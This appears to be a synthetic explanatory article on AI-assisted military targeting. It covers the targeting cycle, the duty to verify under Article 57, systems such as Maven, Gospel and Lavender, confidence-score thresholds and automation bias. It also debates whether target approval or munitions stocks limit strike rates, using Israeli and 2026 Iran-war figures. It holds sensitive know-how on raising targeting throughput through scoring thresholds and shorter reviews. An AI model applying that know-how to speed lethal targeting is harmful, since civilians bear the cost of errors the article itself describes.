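# Target selection as the limiting step in modern warfare: machine confidence scores, review time and human trust

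## How a target is chosen and where machines enter the process

Targeting is how an armed force chooses what to attack, ranks its choices and matches each one to a weapon or some other response. The *targeting cycle* consists of finding a possible target, identifying it, approving it, striking it and assessing the result. Many officers and analysts argue that the first three steps now limit a campaign more than firepower does, because forces can strike more targets than their staffs can find, identify and approve. To ease this limit, several armed forces use software that sifts imagery, intercepted messages and other data and proposes targets. The software often gives each proposal a number that users read as the chance that the proposal is right.

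A person still gives the formal approval. The value of that approval depends on what the person has to judge, how much time they have and what the machine has scored.

The United States publishes much of its targeting procedure. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for targeting across the American services, divides the cycle into six phases. A commander sets objectives and guidance. Staff develop and rank targets, work out which weapons or other means could affect them, and put a plan to the commander, who decides and assigns forces. Units then plan and carry out the missions, and analysts assess what happened. The phases can overlap, and for some targets the whole cycle must take hours or less.

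### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The time available for review depends mainly on whether the force knew about the target beforehand. *Deliberate targeting* covers known targets that staff plan against in advance, over days or longer, such as a bridge, an ammunition depot or an air-defence headquarters. *Dynamic targeting* covers targets that come up during current operations, usually within the present 24-hour period, such as a mobile missile launcher that has just left its shelter.

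The selection of a deliberate target starts with a *target nomination*, a proposal by a person or a machine that a particular object or person be approved for attack. (American staffs also use "nomination" later, when a unit puts forward an already validated target for a given day's operations.) Staff open an electronic folder for the intelligence, operational and legal information, and add the target to a list of candidates. A board must then check the target against the commander's guidance and the law before it can be considered for the ranked list that the commander approves.

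American intelligence agencies can vet a candidate target before the board sees it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make this vetting optional and advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies' capacity and leave too little for high-risk targets. They also plan for cases where the ranked list holds more targets than the available forces can hit in the period, and planners then draw a cut line across the list. This general doctrine allows for shortages of both vetting capacity and forces, so it does not show which one limits operations in a particular war.

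Dynamic targeting fits the same work into whatever time the target allows. The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general standard of intelligence but accept that staff may know a fleeting target in less detail. *The Current Targeting Process* (Pratzner, 2016) describes the American and NATO versions as identical, with six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Pratzner, a former commander of the US Air Force Targeting Center, sees equal demands to speed the cycle up and to slow it down. He reports that the targeting staff wanted more time in every planning effort he worked on over 17 years.

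### One truck, from detection to assessment

Suppose a surveillance drone films a covered truck as it parks beside a farm shed. The truck is on nobody's list.

*Find.* An analyst, or a program that scans the video, notices the truck. At this point it is only an "emerging" target. Staff may pursue it at once, hand it to the deliberate process, keep watching, or discard it. If it turns out to be protected, they add it to the no-strike list.

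*Fix.* Staff turn more sensors on the truck to establish what it is and exactly where it is. The main product of this step is *positive identification*, which means being as certain as the force's own rules require that the target is what it is believed to be and may lawfully be attacked. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define the term more narrowly, by its methods (visual recognition, electronic signatures, friend-or-foe signals), and their definition contains no percentage. Staff also estimate how long the truck will stay within reach, and that estimate limits the time available for later checks of the target.

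In the *track* step, a sensor keeps the truck in view. If the truck drives under trees and the camera loses it, staff will probably have to repeat the fix, because the truck that comes out may be a different one.

*Target.* Most of the checking happens in this step, and the Joint Chiefs warn that it can take a long time. Staff compare the location with the no-strike list, which includes hospitals, schools, embassies, religious sites and other protected places. A place can be on the list for reasons of policy as well as law, so attacking it does not always break the law, according to a national reservation to the NATO (2016) targeting doctrine. Operations staff check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders on when it may use weapons. The commander makes the decision with advice from a military lawyer.

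Staff must also estimate the harm to civilians, which depends on the choice of weapon. A large bomb would destroy the truck and bring down the shed on anyone inside, while a small missile might not. Staff may therefore consider several pairings of weapon and target, estimating the civilian harm for each. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) contained the American rules for both this estimate and protected places. The 2018 manual does not allow a casualty figure alone to decide the matter, and if concern about civilian harm exceeds a set level, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Once these checks are complete, someone with the authority approves or refuses the strike.

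In the *engage* step, the order goes to an aircraft or a battery. Those who carry it out keep checking the target, because a family may have walked up to the targeted truck since the approval.

*Assess.* Analysts look at whether the weapon hit and what it damaged, and a confirmed miss may lead to a second strike. The Joint Chiefs expect this final phase to produce estimates of the battle damage, the weapon's performance and the collateral damage, along with advice on whether to attack again. They do not list a judgment on whether the target was correctly identified, although a study of collateral damage may reveal a mistake. A force can therefore confirm quickly that it destroyed the truck without ever finding out whether the truck carried rockets.

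### What the truck is, what it does and whether anyone may attack it

An officer who reports that the staff have "identified" the truck could mean quite different things.

The officer may mean that the object is a truck and not a tractor or a bus. This is a question about appearance, which a person can usually settle by looking at a good image. An engineer can train a model on thousands of labelled pictures to do the same.

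Or the officer may mean that this truck carries rockets. That is a claim about function, which cameras can't confirm because a tarpaulin covers the cargo. Analysts infer the cargo from where the truck came from, who loaded it, what the driver said on the phone and what similar trucks did last week. Any of these inferences can be wrong even if the vehicle is correctly identified as a truck.

The officer may also mean that the force may lawfully attack the truck. For that to be true, the truck must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The expected harm to civilians must also not be excessive in relation to that advantage. An otherwise lawful attack may therefore become unlawful if the truck moves next to a crowded clinic, even though the truck, its rockets and its function are unchanged.

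A model usually scores only what an object is, such as "truck", or its function, such as "rocket truck". A score of 0.95 for "truck" doesn't indicate whether it carries rockets, and neither label covers the people standing next to it. The model's output still informs the legal judgment. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025), an article on international humanitarian law, identifies three legal decisions that depend on intelligence: whether the target is a military objective, whether the expected harm is proportionate, and which precautions would be effective. An error about the truck's cargo affects all three.

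### The duty to verify

The central legal rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that the attack is not directed at civilians or at specially protected persons or objects. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the Protocol. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) argues that the duty to verify was already law before the Protocol codified it, which would make it binding on both countries as well.

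Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, reads the rule as a duty of effort. An attacker must use the most effective means reasonably available, seek more information when in doubt, and update old information if time has passed since the decision, but need not own the most advanced sensors or be right every time. Bombing on mere suspicion breaks the law. One of his examples is Iraq in 2003, where American forces used satellite telephone intercepts to locate enemy leaders. An intercept locates only the telephone, which the owner may have handed to someone else.

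What counts as "feasible" is open to interpretation. When Algeria joined the Protocol, it declared that it would judge feasibility by the circumstances, information and means available at the time, according to the text reproduced by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. On that reading, the duty is lighter when there is less time. Quéguiner accepts that targets which appear suddenly call for a faster analysis against criteria fixed in advance, but insists that the faster procedure must leave room for real precautions. He cites Human Rights Watch's account of the 2003 campaign, in which estimates of civilian harm usually worked rather well for pre-planned targets but much less well for emerging ones, because staff lacked time for a sufficiently precise assessment. This is one organisation's judgment of one war, but it does show that short reviews caused problems well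 before the current generation of software.

Article 57 gives no percentage for how certain an attacker must be. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, object to setting a single threshold for being "certain enough" because they think it neither reflects practice nor captures the balance that the law requires. Their objection applies to a program that treats a target as identified whenever the confidence score exceeds 0.8, regardless of what the target is or who is nearby.

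### Where the machines enter

A *decision-support system* is software that gathers and ranks information or recommends an action, while a person formally decides. Three names come up constantly in the public debate.

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, combines data from many sensors on a digital map and helps staff identify targets. The targets it nominates are objects. It grew out of a project for labelling drone imagery that began in 2017, according to LexisNexis' *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core U.S. military system, memo says*. Every American combatant command now uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In a memo of 9 March 2026, which DefenseScoop (2026) obtained, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg moved to make it an official programme with stable funding.

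Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Lavender, another Israeli system, rates people. Intelligence officers told the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that it marks men as likely members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, whereas the Israeli military calls it a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

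How a reviewer can check the machine depends on whether the target is an object or a person. A rocket launcher can be recognized by its appearance, so a second person can examine the same image. Membership of an armed group is not visible, so a model has to infer it from contacts, movements and messages, and a reviewer who wants to test the inference has to go back through all of them.

Machines can also be used well before a target is nominated. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account by Airwars, an organisation that monitors civilian harm, follows a fictional man called Christo through an attack of this kind. One program flags unusual truck traffic in satellite images. Others translate an intercepted text message, match the telephone to Christo's name, rate him as a likely enemy and classify the figures in the drone video. The story is a critic's invention and cannot show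 how often this happens, though Airwars says that advanced militaries already use the technology in it. It does illustrate a structural problem, because the analyst approves a single recommendation that rests on several model outputs, each with its own chance of error.

The same kind of software can also support caution. Palantir's Target Workbench can search data for signs that civilians or civilian infrastructure are at risk, according to one of the company's engineers in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* The engineer was describing a demonstration, which does not show how many civilians the tool would miss in a real district.

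### Scores, thresholds and the people who review them

A *confidence score* is a number that a model attaches to its output. If the program draws a box around a truck and prints "rocket truck, 0.87", the score is 0.87. *Calibration* is the agreement between scores and results. If the model is well calibrated, about 87 in 100 boxes with that score contain rocket trucks. Calibration can change with the *base rate*, the share of true targets among everything the system examines.

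A *threshold* is the score above which the system shows an output, nominates it or treats it as identified. With a threshold of 0.8, the truck at 0.87 reaches the analyst and another at 0.74 does not. A commander who wants more targets can lower the threshold to 0.7 and get them the same afternoon, usually with more mistakes among them. *Precision* is the share of nominations that are true targets, so if 40 of 50 are, precision is 80 per cent. In the Airwars story, the system rates residents from 1 to 10 and classifies anyone at seven or above as a member of the opposing army. Christo scores seven, so with a threshold of eight the system would not have classified him as a member, although the analyst was already looking into him because of his phone and the intercepted message.

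The *review window* is the time a person has, or takes, to check a nomination before approving or rejecting it. Christo's analyst, who has three minutes, skims some translated posts and a list of contacts, skips the remaining evidence and confirms the rating. An officer who has an hour may still take only one minute on a case that looks routine.

*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. In an error of commission, the person acts on the machine's wrong advice. For example, the program labels a water tanker as a rocket truck, and the analyst approves it although the hose is visible. In an error of omission, the person misses something the machine did not flag. The program might put no box around a minibus behind a shed, and an analyst who would have spotted it on an unmarked image never looks there. Omissions are harder to catch afterwards because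 the record contains no wrong recommendation.

*Algorithm aversion*, the opposite fault, is rejecting a machine's output even though it is more reliable than one's own judgment. An officer who saw the program mistake a tractor for a launcher last week may dismiss its next twenty nominations and trust their own tired eyes instead. The approval rate alone is not enough to identify either fault. A reviewer who accepts 95 of 100 nominations may be deferring to the machine, or may have checked each one carefully and found 95 correct.

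## The case that choosing targets, not firepower, is the limiting step

A staff that spends two hours on each target can keep up with a campaign that strikes ten a day, but not with one that needs a thousand, however many bombs are available. Some senior officers argue that a large war now looks like the second case. In *The Human-Machine Team*, published under his initials, the Israeli intelligence officer Yossi Sariel writes that "humans are the bottleneck" (Y.S, 2021). Hart (2025), a retired air vice-marshal who spent more than 30 years as an intelligence officer in the Royal Air Force, argues in *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* that the alliance's targeting organisation is "not fit for purpose" because it cannot handle hundreds of targets a day.

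Choosing targets is the limiting step if extra bombs would add few useful strikes at present, while extra targets that staff have identified and approved would add many. This can be true even when weapons are limited.

### A process runs no faster than its slowest stage

Suppose a force's sensors and software pick out 2,000 possible targets a day. Forty reviewers work ten hours each and need two hours per target, so they review 40 × 10 ÷ 2 = 200 a day. Assume for now that they approve every one. The force has aircraft and weapons for 400 strikes a day.

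This force will carry out 200 strikes a day, the smallest of the three numbers. Doubling the weapons or the detections would not add any strikes. Doubling the detections would only raise the number of possible targets that nobody looks at from 1,800 a day to 3,800. One more reviewer would add five strikes a day.

Now suppose that software gathers the images, intercepts and map data for each file, so that a review takes half an hour. The reviewers can approve 800 targets a day, but the force has weapons for only 400, so weapons become the limit. Review is four times faster, but strikes have only doubled, and speeding up review further would not increase them. Whether target selection is the limiting step therefore depends on the force, and can change from one month to the next.

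In practice, reviewers reject some detections. If half of the detections are wrong and the reviewers catch every error, the original 200 reviews a day produce 100 approvals. A filter that raised the share of correct detections from 50 to 80 per cent would increase approvals to 160 a day without shortening any review.

A daily total of completed files also doesn't show whether each review finished before the target moved. If a missile launcher stays in the open for 40 minutes, it will be gone before a two-hour review ends. Forty more reviewers would double the number of files the staff complete in a day, but each file would still take two hours. Against mobile targets, the force has to shorten the review or put several people on the same file.

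Staff can prepare for a war by building a *target bank*, a stock of targets ready for attack. Suppose the invented force starts with 5,000 targets in its bank, strikes 400 a day and adds 200 a day. The bank shrinks by 200 a day and lasts 25 days. During that time, weapons limit the rate of strikes. Afterwards the force can strike only the 200 targets it adds each day, and pilots wait for targets while there are still bombs in the depot.

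### Why Sariel thinks that people cannot keep up

Sariel wrote his book during a year of study at the National Defense University in Washington. His main military example is Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, which he says had more than 100,000 rockets and hid launchers among homes in towns and villages. Hezbollah fired more than 4,000 rockets at Israel in 33 days in 2006, and Sariel expected thousands a day in the next war. He describes the difficulty as finding tens of thousands of hidden launchers and attacking them without killing the people around them.

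He considers the supply of targets decisive because of how he thinks wars end. He argues that fire from a distance, which used to support other military efforts, has become the main way to win, and that an enemy will want to stop soonest if each day leaves it worse off than the last. That takes a steady flow of new targets, but armies have usually prepared most of their targets before the war, and many of those then went out of date.

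Sariel asks readers to imagine 80,000 targets before a war and 1,500 new ones each day during it. He estimates that without machines, the first 80,000 would take thousands of investigators several years. Within weeks or months, nobody could say which of those targets were still relevant.

Sariel gives no time per target, but his estimate implies about 100 hours. Two thousand people who each work 2,000 hours a year for two years put in eight million hours, or 100 hours for each of 80,000 targets. If a target then stays valid for about 60 days, staff must recheck or replace some 1,300 a day to keep the bank full. At 100 hours each, that would take about 13,000 people working ten-hour days, which few armies could spare. At two hours each, it would take about 270 people. The argument therefore depends heavily on how long it takes to update an old target, and he offers no measurement of this.

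During the war itself, he sees delays in finding new targets, approving them, getting through the data, and passing the results to the units that fire. Approving targets in seconds therefore gains a commander little if, for example, nobody has found the launcher.

Sariel's remedy is a "targets machine" that would use all the data and sensors in the field to predict where targets are and whether they are still relevant. Investigators would share decision-making with it. He also wants it to establish whether enemy fighters are at a launcher and when a strike would spare civilians, so he is arguing for better-timed strikes as well as more of them.

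Sariel's figures of 80,000 and 1,500 are goals. His experience makes his description of where the work slowed down more credible, but he was also arguing for a programme. He does not ask in this argument whether Israel had enough weapons to strike 1,500 new targets a day.

Under Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, the Israeli army was evidently expanding both its ability to find targets and its firepower. Hayman and Kaduri (2023), writing for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describe "exposure" of the enemy as a core element of the army's idea of victory under Kochavi. On this view, the army could not destroy the enemy without accurate information about it. They also list a larger stock of bombs among the capabilities that Kochavi strengthened.

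### Israeli target production in numbers

Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate set up a targets centre in March 2019, according to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’* (2022). Kochavi told a conference in 2022 that the centre had connected existing sensors to artificial intelligence and had needed almost no new ones. If he was right, this is good evidence that choosing targets, not firepower, is the limiting step, because the army already had the raw data and output rose when it found a faster way to turn that data into targets.

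The Jewish Press (2024) quotes further figures from Kochavi, who says the centre has hundreds of officers and soldiers. Ynetnews published *Seek and destroy* in about the fourth week of the Gaza war, which began on 7 October 2023. *32,000 Air Targets Struck* (2024) is the IDF's own tally up to 2 April 2024.

| Where the figure appears | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| JNS | A year's output now takes "a month or two, depending on the arena" | Targets that the centre identifies |
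| The Jewish Press | 50 a year in Gaza in the past, 100 a day during the May 2021 operation | New targets, of which the forces attacked half |
| Ynetnews | About 150 a day | Targets that the centre produces and sends to the forces |
| Ynetnews | Over 12,000 | Targets identified, in the headline; targets struck, in the text |
| IDF | About 32,000 | Targets in Gaza struck from the air |
| IDF | More than 3,600 | Targets that the centre marked as potential threats during the war |

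All of these figures appear to come from the Israeli military or its former chief of staff. None of the four publications mentions an outside check or reports how many targets turned out to be what the analysts had believed. A higher total could mean that a unit worked faster or that it required less evidence for each target.

One of Kochavi's comparisons, a year's targets produced in one or two months, implies a rate six to twelve times faster, while the other, from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, implies a rate 730 times faster. The larger number compares ordinary years with days of war, when an enemy moves, fires and communicates and the army points its sensors at one small territory, so some of the rise would have happened without any software. The forces attacked only half of the targets from May 2021, so something other than the supply of targets must have limited the number of strikes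 in that operation.

Kochavi's account of the northern front is similar. He described strikes that destroyed ammunition on a known floor of a seven-storey building, left the building standing and hurt no civilians. These took place once every two or three weeks, and sometimes once a week. If his description is accurate, careful selection made such strikes possible. But slow target production clearly did not keep them so rare, because the centre produced a year's targets in a month or two.

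The wartime figures are hard to reconcile. Ynetnews reports that the centre entered the war with several thousand targets in Gaza and tripled its list. If 12,000 is the tripled total, the centre began with about 4,000 and added 8,000 in less than four weeks, or about 300 a day rather than 150. The IDF's figure of 3,600 over roughly 180 days comes to only 20 a day. Perhaps the phrase "marked as potential threats" covers only some of the centre's targets, but the tally includes no explanation of the phrase.

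One pattern in these numbers does fit the claim. If the 12,000 were strikes, the forces hit about 450 targets a day in the first four weeks. Subtracting them from the 32,000 leaves 20,000 for the next five months, or about 130 a day. That is close to the reported rate of target production, as one would expect from the example of the shrinking target bank. But the match may be a coincidence. The first total may include fire from ships and artillery. The arrival of ground troops, the November truce or a wish to save bombs could also have slowed the bombing.

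Ynetnews also reports a case where the time per target mattered more than the daily total. A sensor picked up a Hamas squad preparing to fire an anti-tank missile at Israeli troops. Within six minutes, by this account, staff had turned more sensors on the squad and assigned a nearby jet, which destroyed it. The case shows what a fast process can achieve, but it may not be typical, since armies tend to publicise their best results.

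### The meeting of 9 October 2023

According to Ynetnews, the scale of the war caught the targets centre off guard because Military Intelligence had never rehearsed a full war against Hamas. The Israeli journalist Nahum Barnea's account in Ynet of a meeting on the third day of the war suggests the same. *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence* (Anzalone, 2025) summarises that account for the American site Antiwar.com.

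Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that the military was already bombing 1,500 targets a day. Netanyahu banged on the table and asked, "Why not 5,000?" When he heard that the military lacked the intelligence for that many strikes, he replied that he was not interested in targets and told the military to take down houses and bomb with everything it had.

If this is accurate, it is unusually direct evidence. A prime minister was pressing for more bombing and was told that the obstacle was a lack of intelligence, not of aircraft or bombs. However, Barnea's sources are unnamed, and Anzalone's summary appeared well over a year after the meeting, when people on either side of the argument had reasons to present themselves well. The figure of 1,500 refers to strikes, and the summary mentions no independent check of it.

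The arithmetic is at least plausible. A bank of 4,000 targets, with 1,500 strikes and 150 additions a day, would last about three days.

Netanyahu's reported answer also shows that the claim depends on a condition, since targets can run short only for a force that insists on having a reason to attack each one. *From Iran and Hezbollah to Gaza and Lebanon* (Limor, 2023) reported within days of the meeting that the war plan covered thousands of targets, including people who had previously had immunity. An army can increase its supply of targets by hiring analysts, but also by widening the category of people it may attack or by changing the inputs to Lavender, the Israeli system that rates people. A rise in the number of targets may therefore reflect a change of policy more than a gain in speed.

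### Twenty people against two thousand

The American version of the argument grew out of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War* describes Task Force 714, a special operations force whose units had trained for rare, precise raids. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the task force had to find and dismantle al-Qaeda in Iraq's secret network.

In *Capturing Flying Insects*, Lewis (2016), a US Army cyber officer, writes that such enemies increased the demand for intelligence until it tested "human processing power". He credits special operations forces with linking the agencies that held different pieces of evidence, so that one raid in Iraq helped them find the next target. But he thought this method was hard and costly to expand because it needed so many trained and experienced people.

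Lewis wanted machine learning to do part of the sifting and expected this to make targeting more careful. A computer could check an aid organisation's database and find that a suspected insurgent stronghold was a hospital, whereas the existing process relied on the commander happening to know. He argues from experience and from comparisons with financial trading, and gives no count of targets that forces missed because analysts were too slow.

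The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its use of the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Probasco (2024) says that the corps, with a targeting cell of about 20 people, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 people and which many regard as the most efficient in American military history.

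A hundredfold cut in staff would strongly support the view that people had been the limit. But Probasco does not define "performance", which could mean targets per day, minutes per target or accuracy. The passage has no footnote, and the report relies largely on a visit to one exercise and unattributed interviews with people from the corps, the Pentagon and the contractors. Her centre is independent of the army but did not test the result. The comparison is also between a cell facing a real enemy in Iraq and a corps on exercise.

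The two staff numbers may not cover the same work either. The 2,000 could include people elsewhere who supplied the Iraq cell with intelligence, and the 20 do not include the engineers at the 21 or more companies that helped develop Maven.

Her description of the software suggests that much of the time saved could come from faster searching and file handling rather than from a shorter judgment about the target. Before Maven, Army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy access to satellite data. Maven provides that access, highlights images for an analyst to look at, and sends the request from the analyst to the commander and then to the firing unit. Without it, staff collect the data, match the weapon and ask for permission by hand. A force could keep the time saved on searching and file handling even if it gave its reviewers as much time as before.

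According to Probasco, Army leaders hope Maven will help units make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Maven has supported American operations against Iran, according to the journalist Katrina Manson in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war. But the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on the system's performance (Al-Monitor, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell how many of those strikes depended on it.

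### NATO's plan for a tenfold increase

Hart writes that during its 2011 campaign in Libya, NATO struggled to attack 20 to 30 targets a day, even against a relatively weak state. A colleague from that operation complained to him about obsolete technology and "Post-it note" methods. Hart blames the targeting organisation for a significant part of the difficulty but grants that a shortage of aircraft also contributed. He doesn't say how much each contributed, and he cites no outside study of the 20-to-30 figure.

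Hart identifies several obstacles within NATO's targeting organisation. NATO has few targeting specialists, because each needs formal training and accreditation, and Hart does not believe it could hire enough of them for a war against an equal opponent. Its computer systems cannot manage data fast enough, and its member states have different legal and political constraints.

Hart proposes a digital system, using cloud computing and artificial intelligence throughout, that would raise capacity more than tenfold without adding targeting staff. From a base of 20 to 30 strikes a day, that would mean at least 200 to 300, in line with the hundreds he expects such a war to require. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited body in Germany, published the proposal. Hart reports no trial in which a system achieved this increase, and he is a senior adviser to Oracle, which sells cloud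 computing.

The proposal would also change who makes the decision. Commanders would delegate authority in advance to units near the front, which could keep finding and attacking targets if they lost contact with headquarters. Attacks on some strategic targets would remain under tight central control. Hart argues that the response to enemy artillery or missile systems may have to be faster than any human decision, so the software could match a weapon to the target and direct the attack, potentially with nobody involved in the decision. Some of his tenfold gain would therefore come from dropping human approval, since in the invented example a target that nobody has to approve uses none of the reviewers' 400 hours a day.

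## The case that the limit lies elsewhere: munitions, organisation and strategy

If NATO approved the 200 to 300 targets a day that Hart's plan implies, it would need at least as many weapons a day to strike them. Some critics of the target-selection claim doubt that stocks could support such a rate for long. Others think the delay comes from how headquarters divide work and authority, which new software does not change. A more basic objection is that a force can strike many more targets and still not win.

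### Munitions

Ukraine is the usual example of a shortage of weapons. In the winter of 2023–24, while Congress held up an American aid package, Ukrainian gunners had to ration shells, and drone crews could see Russian vehicles that the gunners had no shells to spare for. Software that nominated more vehicles would not have helped them hit more, though it might have helped them save shells for real howitzers instead of firing at decoys.

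The United States had much larger stocks when it went to war with Iran in 2026. Its campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February alongside Israel's and lasted 39 days before a ceasefire. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has tracked seven of the munitions involved. Its paper *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* estimates that American forces used about half of their Patriot and THAAD interceptors (which shoot down incoming missiles) and new PrSM ground-launched missiles, and about a third of their Tomahawk and JASSM cruise missiles. CSIS still thinks enough munitions remain for any plausible course of the war with Iran, but it is more worried about a war with China.

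A commander can run out of a weapon while the country still has many in stock. The United States had an estimated 3,100 Tomahawks before the war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Munitions Used vs. Iran Will Take Years to Replace*. Its ships fired more than 1,000, which CSIS's *Last Rounds?* suggests could be nearly all the Tomahawks available in the region. About two-thirds of the national stock remained on other ships and in depots, but ships cannot yet reload Tomahawks at sea and have to return to port.

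American officials told CBS News that the United States still had a significant stockpile of some guided bombs, including the JDAM, an ordinary bomb with a guidance kit (*Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*). A JDAM costs less than $100,000, while a Tomahawk or JASSM costs about $3.5 million. But an aircraft has to fly fairly close to its target to drop a JDAM, so these bombs are of little use until the enemy's air defences are weak.

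The worst shortage was in interceptors. CSIS put the pre-war Patriot stock at roughly 2,300. By late July, between 759 and 827 Patriots and 234 to 278 of 452 THAAD interceptors were left, according to CSIS estimates in Stars and Stripes (2026). Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026) reports that the United States received only 172 new Patriots in the 2026 financial year. At that rate, replacing 1,000 would take almost six years. CSIS estimated in May that stocks would recover in 2029 if the war did not resume.

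Later figures are higher. Sada El-Balad's *نيويورك تايمز*, an Egyptian outlet's summary of New York Times reporting from around the start of December, puts the number of Patriot missiles used at more than 1,500 and the number left at fewer than 1,700. These figures imply a pre-war stock of around 3,200, so the newspaper's sources and CSIS may be counting different versions of the missile. By both counts, the war cut the stock by about half or more.

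The United States, Israel and the Gulf states together used almost 4,200 defensive munitions in the first 16 days of the war, or about 260 a day, according to an analysis quoted in The New Arab's *US missile defences may take years to rebuild after Iran war* (2026). The total does not show Israel's share. Defending Israel before this war had already reduced the American stock of interceptors.

A shortage of interceptors can limit how many targets a force can strike, because the bases that launch the bombers need protection. If interceptors run low, the commander has to accept more damage, move the aircraft further away or stop bombing. In July the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, warned privately that the shortage could hamper the protection of American forces and allies, according to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing*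 (2026). *Arsenal of Procrastination* (2026), by JINSA, an American institute that works on security ties with Israel, quotes an official who told The Washington Post that month that there were not enough munitions "to safely sustain operations".

President Trump disagrees. He wrote in August that the country had massive amounts of munitions, "especially of certain types", and in September that it had virtually unlimited amounts of mid- to high-grade ammunition. Within days of the second post, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the war had caused "strategic inventory shortfalls", according to The Business Times' *US facing strategic inventory munitions shortfalls due to attacks on Iran*. Trump's August statement may be true of guided bombs, but it is hard to reconcile with the interceptor figures.

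### Organisation

*Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published in August 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, puts organisation and procedure first among its recommendations. Robert Tollast, Noah Sylvia and Matthew Savill, who wrote it, argue that fast, large-scale targeting requires changes in process, culture and the delegation of authority as well as advanced technology. They think public attention goes mostly to the software and far less to the people and procedures around it.

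Suppose a review takes two hours and the file then waits six hours for the signature of an officer who is asleep, travelling or dealing with other files. Software that cuts the review to half an hour would reduce the total from eight hours to six and a half. Changing the procedure so that a deputy can sign within an hour would reduce it to three, without any new software.

Coalitions add further delays. One country may need its own lawyer to approve a target that an ally has already cleared, or two countries may prepare and strike the same radar because neither can see the other's target list. RUSI recommends that allies align their policies, procedures and systems, partly to prevent such duplication. It also recommends preparing commanders for decentralised decisions while keeping robust safeguards for civilians. Decentralisation can conflict with those safeguards, because a headquarters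 often requires a second signature to catch mistakes.

In RUSI's view, passing a target from any sensor to any decision-maker and any weapon is more a guiding vision than an operational reality for European forces, despite significant progress in Ukraine and the Iran war. Its paper focuses on Britain, which is building a Digital Targeting Web. RUSI expects that in a near-future war between British and Russian forces, even a digitally integrated force would find it particularly hard to sense, find and prioritise targets.

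That last point partly supports the claim that target selection is the limiting step. RUSI and Sariel both see difficulty in the early steps of the targeting cycle, but RUSI puts more weight on changing the organisation. RUSI draws on interviews with officials, service members, industry and other experts, which are a good way to learn where staff think their files get stuck. However, the order of its recommendations is a judgment and does not measure how much time each change would save.

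One European general said he wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day, about 100 times as many as NATO attacked each day in Libya. If a force fired one long-range missile at each of those targets, the entire pre-war American stock of Tomahawks and JASSMs, about 7,500, would last two and a half days. Artillery and drones could take many of the targets in a land war, and a force may want to identify far more targets than it strikes so that it can choose the best. Even so, an army that reorganised itself to approve 3,000 targets a day would probably then be limited by its supply of munitions.

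### What set the pace in Iran

The Iran war is a useful test because American forces had the Maven Smart System and a great deal of firepower, and soon controlled the air. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* gives reasons for most of the changes in the pace of American strikes. The figures for the second and third days come from The Jerusalem Post's reports of running totals by US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East.

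| Period | American targets struck | What probably set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 900 (The Jerusalem Post) or over 1,000 (CSIS) | Forces worked from a list that CENTCOM already had |
| Days 2 and 3 | About 300, then about 500 | CENTCOM was saving scarce long-range missiles |
| Days 7 to 10 | More than before; CSIS gives no daily count | Weaker Iranian air defences let aircraft use cheaper bombs |
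| Day 10 to the end of week 3 | 300 to 500 a day | Aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest, and the supply of new targets probably slowed |

Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* gives the command's own totals after a month as more than 12,300 targets and 13,000 combat flights. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor's (2026) analysis for Newsweek, gives 13,000 targets by the same point. After the first day, forces struck about 350 to 400 targets a day by either count.

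The opening-day strike count is weak evidence of how fast a force can choose targets, although it is the figure people quote most often. CSIS attributes it to a long-standing target list, and RUSI thinks strikes on this scale were possible only because staff had brought together decades of data. Someone may have spent weeks assessing a missile factory in 2019, so the speed of a strike on it in 2026 reflects only how quickly the force can check that the file is still correct and fly the mission. Targets found during the war are a much better test, because the force has to find, identify and approve them while aircraft wait.

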